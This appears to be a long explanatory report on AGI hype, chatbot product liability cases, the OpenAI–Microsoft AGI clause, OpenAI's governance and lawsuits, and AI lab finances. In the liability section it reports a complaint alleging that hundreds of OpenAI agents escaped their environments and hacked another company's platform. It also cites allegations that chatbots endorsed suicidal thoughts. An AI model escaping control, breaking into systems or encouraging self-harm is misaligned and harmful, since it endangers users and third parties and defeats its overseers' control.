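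Hanna and Bender describe two effects of taking the term "AGI" seriously. First, it makes a program that is good at predicting words seem fit for important social work. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said that nobody needs to worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Second, it gives people an excuse to neglect present obligations. Masayoshi Son, the chairman of SoftBank, promised that AGI was coming "very, very soon" when he joined President Trump to announce Stargate, an enormous investment in computing. Hanna and Bender add that such promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate removed that July.

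The AI Now Institute's *AI Generated Business* gives a similar account from the business side. In 2019, Altman said that he had no idea how OpenAI would make money, and that the company had told investors it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. In AI Now's interpretation, the promise of general AI took the place of a business plan. That promise later became a pitch to employers too, because software that can do almost any job would be the ultimate product for automating work.

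These critics show that the term is vague and that it helps companies raise money (some scholars explain how with a theory of "deep hype"), but this doesn't mean that nobody is seriously trying to build general AI. Similarly, nineteenth-century swindlers sold shares in many worthless gold mines, although there was real gold to be found. Goertzel and his friends pursued general AI when it brought them ridicule and very little money. Some of Hanna and Bender's own evidence also suggests that people in the field are serious. They mention that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office, and they take this as a sign of mysticism. They may be right, but he was probably not trying to sell anything to his own colleagues.

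Part of their case is also out of date. In 2025 they could describe a chatbot as a program that is good at one thing, predicting words from other words, and treat autonomous science as another extravagant promise. A year later an AI system did much of the work of proving the Riemann hypothesis. Their political complaint has held up better, because proving a theorem doesn't solve social problems such as housing. They advise readers who hear a promise of AGI to ask which social or political problem it obscures, and that is worth asking whether or not the promise comes true.

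Like Walsh's remark about fundraising, the debunking is a good reason to distrust a company's announcements, but it does not weaken other evidence. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof, for example, did not have to rely on Anthropic's claims.

### How product liability works

In law, whether something counts as a product can determine who pays for an injury. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that if a court classes a chatbot as a product, a well-developed body of rules applies, which some would call "highly punitive".

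Those rules developed alongside mass manufacturing. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads, Courts Reimagine Product Liability for the Digital Age* describes a California court that allowed parents to sue Snapchat's maker over a defective product. The court referred to a 1940s case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, in which a judge remarked that consumers no longer had the means or skill to check whether a product was sound. The manufacturer can check, and it can spread the cost of accidents over the price of every bottle. In the following decades, American courts made manufacturers strictly liable, meaning an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

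The claimant must still show several things, beginning with the fact that a product exists. The Restatement of Torts, a treatise that American courts often follow, defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. AI Laws explains that the definition also includes other things if people distribute and use them in a similar way.

The claimant must then show a defect, such as a crack in one bottle, a design that makes every bottle too thin, or a missing warning on the label. To decide whether a design is defective, many courts ask whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, uses this test to argue that ChatGPT was defective. Other courts compare the danger with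 the cost of a safer design.

Next, the defect must have caused the harm. This is hard to prove with a chatbot, because no two conversations are alike and the injury also depends on what a person does after reading the chatbot's words. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

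The harm must also be of the right kind. Death, injury and damage to property count, but a purely financial loss usually doesn't. A subscriber who owes a penalty because a model got his tax return wrong would probably have to rely on his contract or consumer law.

If the claimant proves all this, the manufacturer pays. Sellers may have to pay too, and so may the maker of a defective component.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

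Megan Garcia tested these rules in October 2024, when she sued the company behind Character.AI, an app that lets users talk with invented characters, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had become attached to one of the app's chatbots and had taken his own life. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company replied that a chatbot is software and not a tangible good. The company also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred her claims.

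On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed. She held that Character.AI was a product for Garcia's claims about alleged faults in the app itself, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas it conveyed or the words it used. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

Conway's reasoning about Google bears on whether the model, as well as the chatbot, is a product. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a finished product and so made that product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model underneath the app, and had supplied computing that the app needed. Alleging only that Character.AI used technology like Google's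 that was already public would not have been enough. She claimed that the model was defective because its human manner led her son to read too much meaning into its words. Conway accepted that these claims, if true, could make Google liable as the maker of a component. On this approach, courts could treat a model in another company's chatbot much as they treat a faulty tyre on another company's car.

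In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman attacks the ruling. He argues that nobody can discuss the defects of such an app without discussing what it does, so design cannot be separated from expression. This seems right about the model's human manner, which depends largely on how it uses words. The argument is less convincing about age checks, which an engineer could add without changing any character's replies, though Goldman believes that the First Amendment forbids the government to require them.

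He also worries that a company that lets others build on its model might be liable for what they build, and would then use the model only in its own products. That could happen, but makers of other components face the same risk, and many keep selling by sharing that risk with their customers through contracts and insurance.

The case ended before a court decided whether Garcia's allegations were true. Conway had ruled on a motion to dismiss, for which a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI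 agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In February, with the settlement still pending, a law firm was claiming a share of it.

Lawyers have read the ruling differently. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* treats it as a finding that the app is a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as open. Treating it as open is safer, because one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts and no higher court reviewed this one. A San Francisco court that joined twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026 may address the question next. According to National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

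A March 2026 verdict raises some doubt about how much the word "product" matters. A California jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The court would not extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, but the plaintiffs won anyway by proving negligence. Under product liability, they would not have had to prove it, an advantage that matters most when the company holds the evidence.

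### Writing software into the law

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own device or in the cloud, which settles by statute a question that Conway left partly open. Its preamble lists AI systems as an example of software. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Components can also be intangible, so it can apply to the maker of a model inside another company's app. The harms it covers include medically recognised damage to mental health.

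The directive also makes defects and causes easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it unless the company rebuts it.

The problem Goldman sees in Florida also exists in Europe, because the directive does not treat information as a product. A false statement in an e-book, for example, does not make the book defective. A chatbot's answer is information, but it is also what the software does, and no court has yet had to decide which matters more. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. A company that builds a volunteer's published model into something it sells has the manufacturer's duties, but the volunteer does not.

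In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could then sue a developer over a defective design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product, and the developer could not use its terms of service to avoid liability. The bill has not become law. In mid-November 2026, ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that Congress had stopped short of regulating the technology. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

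### Harm without a sale

Courts award damages only after someone has been harmed, which is a problem with relying on liability. Defenders of liability answer that the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful beforehand. This is a good answer in the case of exploding bottles, because a bottler can afford to pay for the injuries it causes and knows roughly how many to expect.

It is a much worse answer for a catastrophe. If a company worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. It therefore has a reason to spend up to $10 billion on preventing the disaster, a tenth of what the expected damage would justify. Insurance could close some of the gap, since an insurer would charge more for a riskier model. But according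 to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic has warned investors that the harm from a catastrophic incident might be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover.

Product liability may also miss a system that nobody sells, since the usual American definition requires a business to have distributed the product. The complaint alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from their protected environments inside OpenAI and hacked into another company's online platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. The victim was not a customer, and the harm did not depend on a sale. The victim could still sue for negligence, and the EU's AI Act and some state safety laws place duties directly on developers. The incident also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that strong business incentives would stop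 companies from deploying AI without adequate oversight, because OpenAI had those incentives and still lost control of its agents.

The complaint is an attempt to reach harm before it happens. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed it in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private claimant cannot win damages under that law but can ask a judge to stop the practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

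- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The first two can happen before any sale. The nonprofits treat the pursuit of general AI as a business practice that a court can forbid, though a researcher might call it an inquiry. They take much of their evidence from the companies' leaders. In 2015 Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and added, "In the meantime, there will be great companies created."

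Other claimants are taking similar legal approaches. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesperson later said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused the pause. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. California's attorney general sued in November, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports.

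No court had ruled on the nonprofits' suit by mid-November, and it faces difficulties. Only someone who has lost money or property can sue under the Unfair Competition Law. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, which California's Supreme Court held in 2023 can count as such a loss. They must also show that the companies are breaking some law or acting unfairly, and an executive's fear of disaster does not prove either. They mainly argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or property of the public.

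A judge who agreed with the plaintiffs would still have to tell the companies what they may not build. The complaint describes AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains. People who agree about everything GPT-6 Astra can do still disagree about whether it fits that description, so a company could not be sure whether it was obeying an order based on it. A ban on deploying systems that break into other people's computers would be much easier to write and enforce.

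## How OpenAI wrote the line between research and product into contracts

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreements under which valuable rights, and later large payments, depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so they had to settle what would count as AGI and who would decide. They changed their answers more than once, and in April 2026 they rewrote the terms so that their payments no longer depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

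### A charity with investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Elon Musk, a co-founder, pledged $1 billion, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), and gave $38 million. The founders soon decided they needed a for-profit company to attract researchers and raise money for computing. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Musk agreed but wanted control of the new company, which the others refused to give him. He left the board in February 2018.

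In March 2019 the remaining founders created what OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Altman explained the cap in a 2020 interview, which Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes. He said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that no single group of investors should have that.

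OpenAI's paperwork for investors opened with a notice in a large purple box. It warned them that they could lose everything and advised them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) of Aestas, LLC, a related company, has a similar notice, which says the company may never make a profit and may put all its cash back into research.

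The comparison to a donation was a little strained, because investors could hope for a hundredfold return. The notice was still useful, because an investor who later complained that OpenAI had preferred research to profit would have signed a document accepting that. Employees signed it too. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

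OpenAI had about 100 employees at the time and planned to work only on new technologies, "not commercial products". Few companies have adopted the research view so completely, but OpenAI had already promised its investors a share of the proceeds.

### "Pre-AGI technologies"

Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion. Announcing the deal, OpenAI (2019) wrote that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus", so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI was free to decide whether to license a technology, and that the licences were meant to pay for building AGI. Microsoft (2019) presented the deal partly as a way to extend Azure, its cloud computing business.

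The phrase "pre-AGI" separated research from product by date. Anything OpenAI made before AGI could be a product, even if it had started as pure research, but AGI itself was to be kept from Microsoft. A term that became known as the AGI clause made this enforceable by ending Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, the clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of the new system, and OpenAI's board had the power to declare that AGI had arrived.

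Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that this was probably an easy concession in 2019, when hardly anyone expected AGI soon. It became less comfortable as Microsoft's investment grew to $13 billion. OpenAI's board could now end its largest backer's rights by announcing a scientific result, or threaten to do so in the companies' next negotiation.

It was also unclear which result the board would have to announce. The Charter's definition depends on economically valuable work, while Brockman's announcement of the Microsoft deal described a system that could master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert, as if it combined Curie, Turing and Bach. A machine that did most paid work slightly better than people do, and never discovered anything, would satisfy the Charter's definition but fall well short of Brockman's description.

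### A definition in dollars

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a financial threshold to their definition of AGI. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises an account by The Information, a technology news site. According to that account, the agreement defined AGI as systems that could outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and could also generate the maximum returns due to OpenAI's early investors, about $100 billion. The agreement was secret. The passage quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, shows that The Information relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

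The $100 billion figure makes more sense beside the caps of 2019. If the early investors could receive at most $100 billion, a system able to earn that sum could pay them off, and OpenAI would then owe them nothing further. On this reading, the definition worked rather like a mortgage, in which the bank's claim on a house lasts until the borrower can clear the debt. The $100 billion measured the debt and not how widely a machine could reason, so a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would have come no closer to the threshold unless somebody paid for the proof.

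The number also left room for argument. The reported test was whether the systems were capable of generating the profits, so OpenAI might have claimed AGI based on a forecast. At the end of 2024 the company was losing money and expected its first annual profit in 2029. Accountants could have disagreed about how much a system was capable of earning, over what period, and how much of the profit was due to the sales staff rather than to the system.

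The clause caused friction in 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure. Landymore reports in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* that OpenAI was considering an antitrust suit against its backer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed claims of reaching AGI as a game played with benchmarks. According to Reuters, he preferred a different measure, a world economy growing at 10% a year. He may well have believed this, but the standard would also have preserved Microsoft's rights for a very long time.

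### The panel and the meaning of "research"

OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, and Microsoft held about 27% of it, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI, so the arrival of AGI would no longer end its access.

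According to OpenAI (2025), the agreement also defined "research" as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. The definition included models intended only for research or for use inside OpenAI. Apart from these models, it did not include a model's architecture or its weights, the numbers that training produces. Microsoft's rights to research would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.

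This line depends on what the company intends. Under that wording, the unreleased model that settled the Navier–Stokes problem would have counted as research if OpenAI meant to keep it in-house, but not if OpenAI meant to sell it. Lawyers can work with this definition because companies record their plans in memos and budgets. A scientist would find it a strange way to identify research, since the model and what people had learned from it would be the same in either case.

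### Ten billion dollars a year

One payment still depended on AGI. OpenAI gave Microsoft a share of its revenue, which Reuters put at about 20%, and under the October terms this would continue until the panel verified AGI. Suppose that OpenAI takes in $50 billion a year:

0.20 × $50 billion = $10 billion a year

A verdict of AGI would have moved about $10 billion a year from Microsoft to OpenAI, so each month of delay would have been worth about $830 million to Microsoft. The October terms spread the payments over a longer period, so the cash would have moved more slowly. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI would have gained $2.7 billion on paper, reducing its net loss to $7.3 billion.

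Stakes of this size also affect the evidence each side gathers. If the panel's answer decided three years of payments, worth $30 billion, either party should be willing to spend up to $300 million to improve its chances by one percentage point. OpenAI would have had reason to commission tests of whatever its models did best, and Microsoft to look for simple tasks that they failed. Both would have found plenty of honest evidence, because the models are very good at some tasks and bad at others.

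The panel would then have had to decide whether a system was "general", and from what date. Researchers can normally leave that question open and report how well a system does at each task. Reuters, like Narayanan and Kapoor, questions whether a laboratory test could settle it. OpenAI's announcement did not name the panel's members or say which definition they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said only that the contractual definition had not changed.

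Other industries have had similar trouble. Investors in a catastrophe bond earn a return for accepting that they may lose their money if, say, a hurricane strikes. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bond covered, according to Reuters. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Companies that buy experimental drugs often promise an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date.

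Drug approval shows that a scientific judgement is possible even when billions of dollars depend on it. Whether a drug works is a hard question, but the agency has legal authority and long-established procedures, and drug companies usually agree with it in advance on what a trial must show. An AGI panel would have had to earn that kind of trust in its first case.

### Fixed dates

OpenAI was already trying to avoid this problem in new deals. When Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion, Altman said that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire found in the filings that Amazon would have to pay $35 billion of that if OpenAI went public or reached an undisclosed milestone. Some speculated that the milestone was AGI. Altman's remark does not quite rule this out, because a deal could require a payment when AGI is reached without ending then.

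On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's payments to Microsoft** | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
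| **Microsoft's licence to models and products** | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| **Where OpenAI may sell access to its models for developers** | On Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | On any cloud |

A simple case shows why both sides might prefer a date. Suppose OpenAI would owe $10 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, and the only doubt is whether the panel will verify AGI at the end of 2027. Microsoft then receives either $10 billion or $40 billion. If both companies put the chance of verification at one half, the expected payment is $25 billion. A fixed payment of $25 billion would be as good for each on average, and they would avoid a fight over whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

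However, OpenAI and Microsoft may have disagreed about the chance. If OpenAI had put it at 70%, it would have expected to pay $19 billion. If Microsoft had put it at 20%, it would have expected to receive $34 billion. No fixed sum would have suited both, so they would have had to trade something else, and the April amendment looks like such a trade. Microsoft got payments that AGI could not interrupt and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI got the cap and the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors. PitchBook (2026), an investment-data firm, puts the cap at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach in less than four years if it paid $10 billion a year.

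OpenAI also had reason to want certainty because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Buyers would want to know how much of the revenue was already promised to Microsoft, which would be hard to tell them if the amount depended on a panel. An analyst quoted in Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* (2026) thought that the amendment put the company on a strong path to a listing. In June, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for one. Fortune (2026) reports that around the same time, Altman set out the goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI", though in 2019 AGI had been the one thing that Microsoft could not sell.

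A year before Brockman spoke of an "AGI era", such a remark might have opened a negotiation.

### What California asked for

The Microsoft agreements settled who would be paid, but California also had a say in whether OpenAI still had to put its mission before its investors, because the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets there. On 27 October 2025 he agreed not to object to the restructuring, relying on commitments listed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

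The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company through special shares that let it appoint and remove the directors. Both bodies have the same mission. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission.

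On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. This rule is strict, but it is narrower than the terms investors accepted in 2019, which put the mission first in everything. Someone must also decide which questions concern safety. If a competitor is about to release a model and OpenAI's staff want another month of testing, for example, the directors may consider the lost sales only if they treat the delay as a question of scheduling rather than safety.

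OpenAI's wording of its mission has also varied. In March 2019, the mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", and the investors' paperwork also mentioned "safe artificial general intelligence". *OpenAI Report Card*, a critique published a year after the restructuring, says that OpenAI quietly dropped explicit references to safety from the nonprofit's mission as part of that change.

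The shorter wording had already appeared in the 2018 Charter, and in its 2025 court filing OpenAI called it the company's one mission since its founding. The memorandum also preserved the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so the edit is weak evidence that OpenAI's legal duties changed. The edit could still matter in a dispute, because a dangerous model that brought great benefits might arguably serve a mission to benefit humanity but would be much harder to defend under a mission to build safe AGI.

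The critics' best evidence is that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who are supposed to restrain the company also run it. The memorandum required one more director to serve only the Foundation within a year, and OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. The critics also object to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and another director held shares. Their complaint about safety teams is less careful. They accuse OpenAI in a heading of dismantling the teams since the change to its mission, but they count four closures over roughly two years, a period that began well before the restructuring.

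OpenAI can answer that it did what it had agreed to do. The memorandum requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards, so this overlap was plainly expected. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI also asked California's governor for stronger safety rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The critics reply that the company's own reforms remain voluntary. They have shown that most of the directors have a conflict of interest, but to show that it has changed a decision, they would need to know what the directors discussed when the safe choice was also expensive.

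### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024 to enforce the mission as a donor, and the case came to trial in Oakland in April 2026. His main claim was breach of charitable trust, the duty of a charity to use a gift for the purpose it accepted the gift for. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that his lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Musk's $38 million had created such a trust and that the turn to a for-profit business had broken it. Musk also claimed unjust enrichment and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. According to DW, he wanted about $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and OpenAI returned to nonprofit status.

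Musk testified that he had accepted the idea of a for-profit arm as long as "the tail shouldn't wag the dog", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its profits would be limited, and it would cease to exist once somebody had "figured out" AGI. OpenAI wrote similar terms into its early contracts, which capped returns and included a licence that ended at AGI. The dispute was therefore about how large the commercial part could grow before it took over. By OpenAI's account, Musk had demanded that either he control the company or his car company, Tesla, absorb it.

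The jury never reached that dispute because, on 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*; Gulf News, 2026). OpenAI had announced both the capped-profit company and Microsoft's first investment in 2019, five years before he sued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day, and the claim against Microsoft also failed.

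The jury was only advisory, so the decision was legally the judge's. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. To revive the case, Musk would have to persuade an appeals court that he sued in time. A court could rule on what OpenAI had promised its donors only after that.

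## How research promises and product sales bring in money

A company that wants to build general AI can raise money on the promise of something it has not yet made, or it can sell what it already has. The largest labs do both, and investors cannot see how much of the share price is for each. OpenAI advised its first investors to think of their money as a donation. Its competitor Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a share offering before it began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that this was more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June.

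### Promises that nobody can check yet

OpenAI was raising money on a promise in 2019, since Altman admitted he had no idea how the company would earn a return. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) tries to explain why investors pay for promises like this.

He describes ordinary hype as short-lived. A company exaggerates what a new technology will do, investors rush to invest for fear of missing out, and disappointment often follows. "Deep hype" lasts longer because it promises to transform civilisation in a distant future, with no fixed date. Investors today can't clearly tell whether the promise is coming true, so they have no obvious moment to give up.

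Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts AGI with insulin, because everyone knows what insulin is for. If a firm promises a better insulin, it must show that the drug controls patients' blood sugar, and it will struggle to recover from a failed trial. A firm that promises AGI can change the definition, move the date or point to a different use.

He lists four uncertainties about the technology itself: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and what it would be worth. He adds others about its effects, including whether humanity would survive it. He argues that this uncertainty, which would normally put investors off, attracts them because people with different hopes can all support the same vague goal. They are supporting a "sociotechnical fiction", an imagined technology that people take seriously because engineers present it in scenarios, prototypes and technical documents.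 Venture capital funds, which tolerate early losses and look for companies that might grow enormously, then supply the money. Their investment makes the fiction more believable, which attracts more investment.

This fits OpenAI's early years well and explains how a vague definition could be worth money to a company. But Belsunces Gonçalves calls his work a theoretical paper, and his evidence comes from statements and documents by people who lead the pursuit of AGI. He doesn't compare their companies with others that made narrower promises, so he can't show that the vagueness brought in the money.

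Researchers could test this idea by collecting several hundred pitches to investors and asking readers who don't know the outcomes to grade how vague and distant each promise was. They could then check whether companies with vaguer, more distant promises raised more money, after allowing for the founders' records and the size of the market. If those companies didn't, or if investors left whenever a company missed a date, that would be evidence against the theory. Until someone runs such a test, almost anything investors do can be made to fit the theory.

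He also ties deep hype to a political programme that treats regulation as obsolete. That is hard to reconcile with what the companies were asking for in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation, and Altman proposed an international body with the power to slow development. The article adds that the companies lose nothing by making such proposals, and that both were releasing their most powerful models and preparing to sell shares at the time. This is a fair reason to doubt their sincerity, but not evidence that they want no rules.

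### A 1% chance of $10 trillion

Suppose that a lab would be worth $10 trillion if it built general AI and nothing if it failed. A simple way to value it is to multiply the prize by the chance of winning it:

1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion

0.1% × $10 trillion = $10 billion

At $50 billion, the lab is a bargain for an investor who believes the 1% figure and five times too expensive for one who believes the 0.1% figure. The two investors may agree about everything observable, including the lab's staff, models and accounts.

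An insurer can tell a 1% yearly risk of fire from a 0.1% risk by counting how many of 10,000 similar houses burn down in a year, about 100 or about 10. Nobody can estimate the chance of achieving general AI this way, because there aren't thousands of similar attempts to count. Even a success would not settle the two investors' disagreement, since both thought it was possible.

Asking experts doesn't solve the problem either. In an August 2026 survey by Anthropic, 39% of American adults and 91% of the company's own employees expected AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, according to the Taiwanese news article *Kevin Roose談AGI競賽* (林, 2026). The employees know the models better, but they also chose to work at Anthropic, and many of them stand to gain from its success. An investor would have to guess how much of the gap comes from knowledge and how much from enthusiasm.

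A promised payoff is also worth less today the further away it is. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year should pay only about $2.5 trillion now for a certain $10 trillion in ten years, so a 1% chance of it is worth about $25 billion. Another five years' delay halves that. A promise with a distant date can't be checked for longer, but its payoff must be larger to be worth the same today. This may be one reason why promises about general AI so often involve the whole economy.

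An early investor can make money even if she is wrong about whether the lab will succeed. If she buys shares when the lab is valued at $10 billion and the next investor is more hopeful, she can sell them at a $50 billion valuation years before anyone learns the outcome. She only has to predict what other investors will come to believe, and a promise that nobody can yet disprove helps persuade them to buy.

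### What the sales bring in

Sales give investors something they can check. Anthropic had to publish its accounts to offer shares to the public, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the latest figures. Revenue was $17 billion in the three months to the end of September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

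Anthropic blames its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on computing bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year deals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the short-term computing at $5 billion. The loss also includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

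Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but it is a poor measure of how the business performed. The company had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As investors valued Anthropic more highly, the shares it owed became more valuable, and it had to record the increase as a loss. Sacra, a data company, attributes $21.9 billion of the quarter's net loss to changes of this kind.

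OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its figures come from the press. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second. Its operating loss, which includes share-based pay, widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, so the loss grew three times as much as revenue.

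In that second quarter, OpenAI lost about $1.84 per dollar of sales, while Anthropic made an operating profit of about 8 cents. In the third quarter, Anthropic lost about 3 cents per dollar of sales.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. By that count, customers had paid for nearly all of the company's spending, and investors for only about $10 billion of it. OpenAI's operating loss in the second quarter alone was larger than that $10 billion, although part of the loss was stock compensation, which uses no cash.

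### What the buyers of Anthropic's shares paid for

Investors changed their minds about Anthropic's value several times in 2026:

| Date | Occasion | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| February | Private investment of $30 billion | $380 billion |
| Late May | Private investment of $65 billion | $965 billion |
| August | Forecast for the share offering | $2 trillion |
| October | Forecast for the share offering | $1.5 to $1.75 trillion |
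| 19 November | Offer price of $83 a share | $1.5 trillion |
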